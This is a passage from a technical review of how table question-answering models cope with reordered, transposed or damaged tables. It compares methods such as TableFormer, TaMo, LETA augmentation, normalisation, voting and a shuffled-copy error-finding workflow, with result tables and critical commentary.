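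The open models and the models fine-tuned on tables gained little or nothing in most cases. TableGPT2 gained the most, from 10.8% to 14.7%.

Dutta and colleagues don't report how the warning affects accuracy on undamaged tables. A model warned about errors might change a surprising but correct value, so a warning that helps with damaged files could lower accuracy on undamaged ones if users put it in every prompt.

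They also tried to train two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Gemma-3-4B, to check tables for damage. The training examples included both original and damaged tables so that the models wouldn't learn to assume damage everywhere. In each example, the model scans the table, then calculates and states an answer. If the table has a relevant fault, the model also flags and repairs it. They put both versions of each table in the same data split, so the training set didn't contain the originals of test tables.

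| Accuracy (%) | Original tables | Damaged tables | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, before | 26.1 | 18.5 | 70.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, after | 31.5 | 23.3 | 73.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B, before | 32.6 | 30.4 | 93.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B, after | 55.9 | 39.1 | 70.0 |

Dutta and colleagues conclude that models can learn to detect and repair damage, but the evidence is weak. Gemma gained 23 points on the original tables and only 9 on the damaged ones, so it may mainly have learned to answer table questions in a useful format. Qwen gained about 5 points on both. Training the same models on the same number of undamaged tables would show how much of the gain comes from learning to repair damage.

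The test set is also small. The percentages are consistent with a set of 92 damaged examples, which would make the gains about four more correct answers for Qwen and eight for Gemma. On shifted columns, Gemma's accuracy fell from 66.7% to 33.3%, probably from four correct answers out of six to two.

### Errors that can change the correct answer

In some other tests, the errors destroy information, so the researchers have to recalculate the correct answer. These tests measure how well models cope with bad data, which is related to robustness, but they don't meet the condition that the correct answer stays the same.

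Wolff and Hulsebos tested models of seven or eight billion parameters without code tools. They removed a cell that the question needed, added duplicate rows, or shuffled the columns. The missing-value tests used tables of about 4,000 tokens and the others about 2,000, which explains the different starting points:

| Accuracy (%) | Llama 3.1 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Missing value, sum | 16 → 8 | 13 → 16 |
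| Missing value, average | 17 → 11 | 11 → 19 |
| Duplicate rows, sum | 41 → 20 | 30 → 31 |
| Duplicate rows, average | 36 → 17 | 36 → 20 |
| Shuffled columns, sum | 41 → 30 | 30 → 28 |
| Shuffled columns, average | 36 → 28 | 36 → 32 |

Wolff and Hulsebos describe the effect of shuffling columns as small in most cases, but Llama lost 11 points on sums. They also report lookup losses of 4 points for Llama and 8 for Qwen. These lookup losses are hard to rely on because the starting accuracies given for them, 50% and 42%, conflict with the 76% and 66% in the paper's full results.

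Duplicate rows did more damage, and the models mentioned them in only 6% to 27% of their responses. An agent could remove exact duplicates with one line of code, but it would first have to check for them and have reason to believe they were errors, since two identical rows in a sales file may be two real sales.

The missing-value results depend on a questionable rule that Wolff and Hulsebos use, which is to calculate the correct answer as if the missing value were zero. This doesn't affect a sum, but it can change an average. If three finals had attendances of 40,000, 48,000 and a blank, the rule gives an average of 29,333, while leaving out the blank, as pandas does by default, gives 44,000. A model that left out the blank would lose credit, although that is the more sensible choice.

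Both models sometimes wrote Python code in their answers although they could not run it. Much of their difficulty was evidently with arithmetic, so it is hard to tell how well they interpreted the faulty data.

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RADAR*, separated these two problems by testing models with and without code. Their benchmark has 53 tasks and 2,980 pairs of a question and a table. Programs insert missing values, placeholders such as 9999, outliers, inconsistent formats or contradictions, such as a taxi ride that ends before it starts. The correct answer comes from a recovered table, in which the researchers have replaced values that other cells determine and removed rows that nobody could repair. The prompt warns the models about all five kinds of error. These are results for two models on the subset that covers every task:

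| Accuracy (%) | No errors | Missing | Placeholders | Outliers | Formats | Contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, direct | 17.0 | 13.2 | 11.3 | 6.2 | 28.3 | 12.5 |
| GPT-4.1, code | 98.1 | 37.7 | 41.5 | 60.4 | 73.6 | 30.4 |
| o4-mini, direct | 83.0 | 49.1 | 58.5 | 56.2 | 73.6 | 32.1 |
| o4-mini, code | 100 | 50.9 | 54.7 | 83.3 | 79.2 | 41.1 |

Models that ran code answered nearly all questions about undamaged tables correctly but left most contradictions unresolved. Their accuracy stayed about the same as tables grew from 2,000 to 16,000 tokens, while the accuracy of models that answered without code fell almost to zero.

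Using code, o4-mini was right 67.6% of the time when the correct action was to drop a row, but only 44.8% when it had to work out a replacement value from other cells. Gu and colleagues found that models often apply a general routine, such as deleting every row with a blank, without identifying the problem. Such a routine gives the right answer for some errors but not others, so a correct answer on this benchmark doesn't always mean that the model understood the error.

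Zhang, Fan and colleagues ran newer models on the same subset of RADAR in August and September 2026. With code, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash improved from 49.8% to 59.7% and GPT-5 Mini from 27.2% to 56.9%, but MiniMax-M2.5 fell from 44.4% to 32.6%. MiniMax-M2.5 may have had trouble using the tool, because in the separate error-finding test it gave 207 invalid responses out of 900 with code and only 8 without.

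They also tested whether the models' main problem was finding the errors or dealing with them. For 154 examples, people identified the relevant errors and decided how to handle each one. The models then answered from the faulty table, from a copy with every relevant error marked, or from a repaired copy:

| Accuracy (%) | Faulty table | Errors marked | Errors repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Plus, direct | 16.2 | 18.8 | 29.2 |
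| Qwen Plus, code | 46.8 | 56.5 | 98.1 |
| MiniMax-M2.5, direct | 35.7 | 31.8 | 67.5 |
| MiniMax-M2.5, code | 25.3 | 33.8 | 92.9 |
| GPT-5 Mini, direct | 18.8 | 22.7 | 37.0 |
| GPT-5 Mini, code | 47.4 | 58.4 | 97.4 |

Given a repaired table, the models with code were right at least 93% of the time, so they could nearly always do the calculation. Without code, Qwen Plus and GPT-5 Mini still got most answers wrong on repaired tables, presumably because the arithmetic was too hard to do in text.

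Marking the errors raised the scores of the models with code by only 8 to 11 points, and the confidence intervals include or touch zero. Repairing the errors added another 39 to 59 points. Even with the wrong cells marked, the models often failed to find the right replacement or to leave out the right rows. Some of the choices scored as wrong may have been defensible, since the benchmark accepts only one answer. But in each case the prompt included the rule that the human reviewers followed, which was to correct a marked value if the table supported a reliable replacement and otherwise to exclude the row.

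## Experiments that try to make systems more robust

TAPAS gives every word in a table a row number and a column number, so moving a row changes the model's input even though the facts are the same. Researchers have tried to keep such changes from causing wrong answers by redesigning the model, training it on altered tables, putting tables into a standard form, and combining results from several versions of the same table.

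### TableFormer: relations instead of positions

TAPAS is a Transformer, as are current language models. Each layer of a Transformer updates a word's vector with a weighted average of the vectors of other words. TableFormer, which Yang, Gupta and colleagues built from TAPAS in 2022, calculates the weights from scores of this form:

*score(i, j) = similarity(i, j) + b(relation between i and j)*

TableFormer uses 13 relations, such as "same row", "cell to its column header", "cell to question" and "other". Each attention head learns one number *b* for each relation. TableFormer doesn't number rows or columns, and it restarts the word count at the beginning of every cell. The words within a cell, such as "New Zealand", therefore keep their order, but the cells have no order.

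Reordering the rows or columns of the finals table keeps "Ghana" in the same row as "2013" and linked to "Runner-up", so none of the scores change. A weighted average doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so every cell gets the same vector and the model selects the same cells. This invariance follows from the design and requires no shuffled training examples.

The SQA results match the theory. "Extra training" here means an additional stage of pre-training on synthetic data:

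| Accuracy on SQA (%) | Original tables | Shuffled tables | Variation percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAPAS, base | 61.1 | 57.4 | 14.0 |
| TableFormer, base | 66.7 | 66.7 | 0.2 |
| TAPAS, large | 66.8 | 60.5 | 15.1 |
| TableFormer, large | 70.3 | 70.3 | 0.1 |
| TAPAS, large, extra training | 70.6 | 66.1 | 10.8 |
| TableFormer, large, extra training | 72.4 | 72.3 | 0.1 |

TableFormer was also more accurate on the original tables, although its lead shrank from 5.6 points to 1.8 as the models became larger and better trained. On WikiTableQuestions, it led the best version of TAPAS by 2.2 points.

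Simply deleting the position numbers would not have worked. When Yang, Gupta and colleagues removed position information from TAPAS step by step, its accuracy on the SQA development set fell from 57.6% to 29.1%, because it lost the information about which cells belonged together. TableFormer stayed at about 62% through the same steps, but without the "same row" relation its accuracy dropped from 62.1% to 32.1%.

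*Structural Deep Encoding for Table Question Answering* (2025) was less favourable to order-free designs. It tested combinations of table encodings in BART, the text-generating model behind TAPEX, mainly on synthetic tables of random numbers. Models with absolute positions generalised better than models with only relative ones, and TableFormer's relation scores made no significant difference on their own. The paper suggests that without absolute positions, the part of BART that writes the answer has difficulty locating the relevant information. TAPAS and TableFormer avoid this problem because they select cells rather than write an answer. But some of the synthetic queries require identifying the first few rows of a table, which no order-free model can do, so the test partly favours absolute positions by design.

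Yang, Gupta and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They found only four order-sensitive questions among about 1,800 in SQA, such as "which one is at the top of the table". However, they checked only the 125 questions that TAPAS answered correctly and TableFormer didn't, so they would have missed any that TAPAS also got wrong. The design also increases training time by about 20%.

TableFormer is invariant only to row and column order. In RobuT, it lost about as much accuracy as TAPAS when annotators renamed headers or split columns. Transposing a table would also change its input, because it defines its relations with the top row as the header.

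Some later work instead gives language models more information about order. *TableLoRA* (2025) adds small embeddings of row and column numbers to each layer of a language model to help it identify cells in the same row or column. This may help with lookups, but the extra information about order offers no protection against a shuffle.

### TaMo: a table encoder beside the text

Replacing the position system of a large language model would require retraining much of it. *Table as a Modality for Large Language Models* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2025) instead attaches a separate table encoder to an existing model and calls the combination TaMo.

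The encoder treats the table as a hypergraph, a network in which one link can join any number of points. Each cell is a point, and each row and column is a link that joins all its cells. The finals table has four rows and five columns of data, so it becomes 20 points and nine links. The encoder updates each link from the set of cells it joins, then each cell from the set of links it belongs to. Sets have no order, so shuffling the rows or columns doesn't change the result. TaMo averages the resulting vectors, converts the average into a form the language model can process, and places it before the text.

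The language model still receives the serialized table, so TaMo as a whole is not invariant to order. The serialized text is essential, since accuracy on the main test was below 8% with the encoder's output alone.

That test, StructQA, has 7,500 questions about 500 tables from WikiTableQuestions. They ask for things like the value in a given row and column, or the distinct values in a column. Li and colleagues trained Llama 2 with and without the encoder, then shuffled the rows and columns of the test tables. Consistency is the share of answers that stayed the same:

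| Model | Original accuracy (%) | Shuffled accuracy (%) | Consistency (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 frozen, text only | 37.8 | 29.9 | 31.1 |
| Llama 2 frozen, TaMo | 59.1 | 43.5 | 43.8 |
| Llama 2 fully fine-tuned, text only | 62.0 | 42.9 | 51.5 |
| Llama 2 fully fine-tuned, TaMo | 69.4 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| TAPEX | 12.3 | 9.6 | 54.7 |
| TAPAS | 4.7 | 4.7 | 65.5 |

The encoder raised consistency by about 13 points in both settings. TAPAS had the highest consistency, but Li and colleagues point out that a model can easily stay consistent when it is nearly always wrong.

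The accuracies are less encouraging. Shuffling the tables lowered the frozen model's accuracy by 7.9 points without the encoder and by 15.6 points with it. After full fine-tuning, TaMo beat the text-only model by 7.4 points on the original tables but by less than one point on the shuffled ones. The encoder evidently improved accuracy on ordinary tables more than it protected against reordering.

The questions may explain some of these losses. Three of StructQA's five question types refer to a row by number, and a fourth asks which rows contain a value. If the 2017 final moves to the second row, the host in "row 2" changes from Oslo to Kyoto. Unless the row numbers move with their rows, a model that reads the new table correctly will look inconsistent. StructQA is therefore a questionable test of robustness to changes that preserve meaning.

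On other datasets, Li and colleagues measured accuracy only on unaltered tables. With Llama 2 frozen, the encoder raised accuracy on WikiTableQuestions from 29.9% to 37.1%. With the newer Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy rose only from 53.7% to 56.9%. Training the encoder takes less time than fine-tuning the language model, but the encoder doesn't transfer well to other datasets. When trained on StructQA, it reached only 18.7% on WikiTableQuestions.

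Tchuitcheu and colleagues trained embeddings to be less sensitive to order. The similarity score for Gemma 2 after column shuffles rose from 0.22 to 0.61, but they did not test whether this leads to fewer wrong answers. Dong and colleagues searched for harmful orderings and found them for all ten open models they tested. They left it to future work to develop representations and training methods that resist reordering.

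### Training on altered tables

Data augmentation adds altered tables to a model's training examples without changing the model's design. Yang, Gupta and colleagues tested it as an alternative to TableFormer by training TAPAS with between one and 16 shuffled copies of each SQA table. Its accuracy on the original tables rose from 61.1% to 65.1% with four or eight copies, then fell to 62.4% with 16. The variation percentage fell from 14.0% to 7.0%, still far above TableFormer's. A training set can include only a few of a table's possible orders, so the model learns to depend less on order without becoming invariant to it.

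Augmentation can cover more kinds of changes than TableFormer's design, because the new examples can also have different headers or columns. In LETA, Zhao and colleagues prompted GPT-3 and Codex to write such examples. The prompt for renaming a header contained ten examples by human annotators, each with a header, two rows of data and the new header. To split or mask a column, the model received eight examples with explanations. An ordinary program shuffled the rows and columns. Zhao and colleagues generated examples three times for variety, then trained TAPAS and TAPEX from scratch on both the original and altered tables.

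They compared LETA with rule-based augmentation, in which programs make all the changes to the tables. These are the accuracies on the WikiTableQuestions part of RobuT:

| Test tables (accuracy, %) | TAPAS | With rules | With LETA | TAPEX | With rules | With LETA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original development set | 48.3 | 45.3 | 46.5 | 57.3 | 53.6 | 55.3 |
| Synonyms in header | 38.5 | 40.8 | 42.4 | 48.4 | 51.0 | 52.5 |
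| Abbreviations in header | 35.1 | 38.9 | 40.7 | 44.3 | 48.7 | 50.0 |
| Shuffled rows | 40.6 | 42.3 | 42.2 | 45.7 | 48.1 | 48.2 |
| Shuffled columns | 42.5 | 43.8 | 43.6 | 48.5 | 50.1 | 50.1 |
| Split column | 42.5 | 44.2 | 46.3 | 47.8 | 50.0 | 51.3 |
| Masked column | 45.2 | 45.4 | 45.6 | 54.4 | 54.3 | 54.6 |
| Added column | 47.1 | 47.6 | 47.9 | 50.4 | 53.1 | 54.2 |

LETA raised TAPEX's accuracy on tables with synonyms by 4.1 points, but lowered its accuracy on the original tables by 2.0. Someone whose tables rarely have unfamiliar headers would therefore be better off using TAPEX without LETA.

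Zhao and colleagues don't report how the retrained models scored on the original tables in each separate test. If TAPEX also lost two points on those, it would score about 52.3% on the originals in the synonym test, almost the same as on the renamed versions. That would close the 5.9-point gap, but about a third of the reduction would come from lower scores on the originals. By the same estimate, the gap would shrink from 11.2 points to 6.7 for shuffled rows and from 13.4 to 7.9 for split columns.

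Rule-based augmentation achieved a good part of LETA's gains. For TAPEX with synonyms, it gained 2.6 points, compared with LETA's 4.1. The two methods were nearly equal on shuffled tables, as expected, since both use programs to shuffle. LETA's main advantage was a smaller drop on the original tables, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to more natural examples. But the results table has only one figure for each model, and fine-tuned models vary between training runs, so differences of about a point between the methods could be due to chance.

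LETA's examples cost an estimated $1.50 per 100 renamed headers and $6 per 100 split columns, less than a tenth as much as human-made ones. Its synonyms were nearly as good as the annotators', and 90% had an average rating of at least 4 out of 5. But Codex's column changes were rated much lower than the annotators', so many of the training examples for splitting a column, the most damaging change, were mediocre. Zhao and colleagues did not train a model on human-made examples, so it isn't clear how much better examples would help.

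The tests also include only changes that the training covered. LETA does not train models on transposed tables or converted units. Even training aimed at one change, such as transposition in FREB-TQA or recoverable damage, restored only part of the lost accuracy. This kind of augmentation appears to reduce specific weaknesses without making models robust in general.

### Putting every table into a standard form

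Developers can't retrain a model whose weights are private, but they can control its input. Liu, Wang and Chen therefore tried to undo changes to a table's layout before asking GPT-3.5 the question.

Their method relies on GPT-3.5's ability to recognise headings by their meaning. The model compares the table's first row with its first column and chooses the better set of headings. If it chooses the column, the table is transposed. An ordinary program is better for this step, because GPT-3.5 succeeded only about half the time when it tried to transpose tables itself. GPT-3.5 then proposes a way to sort the table, based on the first three and last three rows. When given the whole of a well-ordered table, it sometimes suggested a needlessly complicated new order.

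These are the results for 837 questions from WikiTableQuestions:

| Accuracy (%) | Original | Shuffled rows | Transposed | Transposed and shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 59.5 | 52.2 | 51.1 | 37.5 |
| Direct answer, normalised | 58.7 | 58.7 | 58.3 | 57.7 |
| Python agent | 55.9 | 47.9 | 12.5 | 9.0 |
| Python agent, normalised | 56.9 | 57.1 | 55.4 | 55.1 |

Normalisation recovered nearly all the lost accuracy and raised the agent's score on tables with both changes from 9.0% to 55.1%. On the original tables, it changed accuracy by about one percentage point in either direction (seven or eight questions).

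This is a far larger recovery than any of the training methods achieved, and it needs only some extra calls to the model. But GPT-3.5 remained as sensitive to layout as before. The method gives it a layout it handles well, so the original problem returns if GPT-3.5 picks the wrong headings.

Sorting also changes the answers to order-sensitive questions. Liu, Wang and Chen examined 50 wrong answers from each approach and traced 10% of the direct approach's errors and 8% of the agent's to this cause. Their final system omits sorting and corrects only the table's orientation, so it has no protection against shuffled rows.

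A simpler defence is to sort every table by a fixed rule, with no model involved. A program could put the columns in alphabetical order by header, then sort the rows by their contents from left to right. If *S* is this procedure, then for any reordering of table *T*

*S(P_r T P_c) = S(T)*

as long as no two columns have the same header. All 2,880 arrangements of the finals table become this one:

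| Host | Runner-up | Score | Winner | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accra | Japan | 1–0 | Norway | 2015 |
| Kyoto | Norway | 4–2 | Ghana | 2017 |
| Lisbon | Chile | 3–1 | Norway | 2011 |
| Oslo | Ghana | 2–0 | Chile | 2013 |

If every arrangement of the table is first converted to the same order, a model that always gives the same output for the same input is no longer affected by the original order, and an attacker gains nothing by rearranging the file. But the new order is a poor one, since the years are jumbled and the column that identifies each final comes last. The system would make the same mistakes on every arrangement, including the original, which it might otherwise have handled well.

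Dong and colleagues didn't test this defence, but their results for GPT-4o on WikiTableQuestions allow a rough estimate of its effect. If an alphabetical order is about as good as a random one, fixed sorting would raise the score on the worst of 20 orderings from 0.65 to 0.78 but lower the score on original tables from 0.95 to 0.78. Keeping the identifying column first and sorting by date would probably do better, but a program would need rules to find those columns in any table.

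Fixed sorting doesn't help with renamed headers and can make them more disruptive. Renaming "Runner-up" to "Second place", for example, moves the column from second position to third, so the model receives both a new name and a new column order. Sorting also discards the original row order, which is needed to answer questions like "what is in the last row?" Adding a column with the original row numbers would preserve that order, but then two arrangements of the same table would no longer produce identical inputs.

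### Voting over several answers

Voting, another option for models with private weights, takes the most common of several answers. *Accurate Table Question Answering with Accessible LLMs* (2026) describes a version that shuffles the table several times, answers from each copy and votes on the results. Orchestra, the paper's own system, does not use this method because real tables often have a meaningful order. For example, rows may run from the latest year to the earliest, and the last column may summarise the others.

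Whether such a vote helps depends on how often the model is right. Suppose the answers from five shuffled copies are independent, and the system needs at least three correct ones. The vote is then right 94% of the time if each answer has an 80% chance of being right, but only 16% of the time if each has a 30% chance. In Dong and colleagues' tests, the same questions seemed to fail under nearly every new ordering. Voting can't correct the answers to those questions, and it could replace a correct answer from the original table with a wrong one.

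Liu, Wang and Chen had more success with votes between different methods. A vote among ten direct answers to each question was 66.4% accurate, and a vote among ten answers from the Python agent was 61.4% accurate. (The paper's text gives these as 64.8% and 63.5%.) Combining five of each raised accuracy to 73.1%, probably because the two methods tend to make different mistakes. The direct method often misread the table, while the agent often wrote faulty code. With the orientation step added, the mixed vote reached 73.6% on the full WikiTableQuestions test set. They ran these votes only on unaltered tables, so the results show that mixed votes improve accuracy, but not whether they improve robustness.

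Disagreement between answers can also indicate which ones may be wrong. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) gives a model the same table in several formats and uses agreement between the answers to estimate confidence. The paper evaluates these estimates with AUROC, the probability that a correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. Agreement across formats raised AUROC by 0.20 to 0.25 on each major question type in WikiTableQuestions, and combining it with repeated sampling raised AUROC further. The method doesn't correct any answers, but a person could check those that differ across formats.

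### Looking for errors in shuffled copies

Zhang, Fan and colleagues use row shuffling to find errors in tables. Their earlier experiments had shown that a model may miss an error in one position but find it in another. In their workflow, Geometry-Balanced Discovery and Intervention, a model inspects five copies of the table, each with its rows in a different random order. It lists the suspected errors in each copy without seeing its lists for the other copies. A program then merges the lists and matches each entry to its original row.

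An agent with Python receives the original table, the question, the merged list and detailed guidance. The guidance is included because finding the errors is not enough. Even with the errors marked, models using code had scored 39.0 to 59.1 points lower than they did on repaired tables. The agent checks each suspected error, corrects a value if the table supports exactly one replacement, drops a row if it is unusable, and otherwise leaves the data unchanged. It then answers the question.

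These are the results for all 313 examples from the RADAR subset, with the same agent without the workflow as the baseline:

| Accuracy (%) | Code agent | With workflow | Gain in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Plus | 54.0 | 64.9 | 10.9 (5.3 to 16.5) |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 41.2 | 49.5 | 8.3 (2.9 to 14.0) |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 32.6 | 51.1 | 18.5 (11.9 to 25.6) |
| GPT-5 Mini | 56.9 | 60.7 | 3.8 (−2.5 to 9.8) |
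| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 59.7 | 67.7 | 8.0 (2.9 to 12.5) |

The 18.5-point gain for MiniMax-M2.5 is partly due to a weak baseline. The model scored 44.4% when it answered without code, and the workflow improved on that score by only 6.7 points.

With the detailed guidance but no list of suspected errors, Qwen Plus had an accuracy of 57.5%. Adding a list from five inspections of the table in its original order raised this to 60.7%, while a list from five shuffled copies raised it to 64.9%. Replacing the detailed guidance with general instructions, while keeping the shuffled copies, lowered accuracy from 64.9% to 58.5%, a difference of 6.4 points (1.6 to 11.2).

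The shuffled copies clearly helped Qwen Plus find errors. The merged list contained every relevant row for 78.7% of the tables, compared with 58.9% when all five inspections used the original order. The effect on final answers is less certain. Shuffling corrected 39 wrong answers and made 26 correct ones wrong, a net gain of 4.2 percentage points, but the interval of −0.3 to 9.0 includes zero.

The comparison may also overstate the value of shuffling. Qwen Plus ran at temperature zero, so five inspections of an identical table would mostly produce the same report. Any source of variety might have improved on those repeated reports. Five inspections of the table in its original order at a higher temperature would be a better control.

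The merged list keeps every suspected error, even if it comes from a single copy. In this case, that works better than a vote. When Zhang, Fan and colleagues kept only rows reported from at least two copies, the share of complete lists fell from 78.7% to 68.8%, presumably because some errors are noticeable only in favourable positions. Merging also produces more false alarms. Among 13 tables with no relevant errors, Qwen Plus reported at least one error in 65% of single inspections and in 77% of lists merged from five inspections.

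The agent therefore has to reject many false leads, and it also mishandles some real errors. Among the 111 tables for which the shuffled copies revealed every relevant row, Qwen Plus still gave 39 wrong answers. It was right on 49 of the 53 undamaged tables whether it had the detailed guidance or general instructions, so the extra rules did not lead it to make more harmful "repairs" to sound data.

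The workflow adds five inspection calls and one repair turn to every question. Each inspection includes the full table, so the method uses many tokens on large tables and can't handle tables that don't fit in a prompt. Most of the improvement in finding errors came from the first few copies. The share of complete lists was 45.5% with one copy, 65.9% with two and 73.5% with three.

The guidance includes detailed rules for three of the benchmark's five kinds of error (missing values, bad values and inconsistent formats), so the gains may be smaller for errors that nobody anticipated. The workflow shuffles only rows, so it does not directly help with unfamiliar headers or column orders. Zhang, Fan and colleagues measured its accuracy only with the tables in their released order and did not test whether rearranging a table beforehand would change the final answers.
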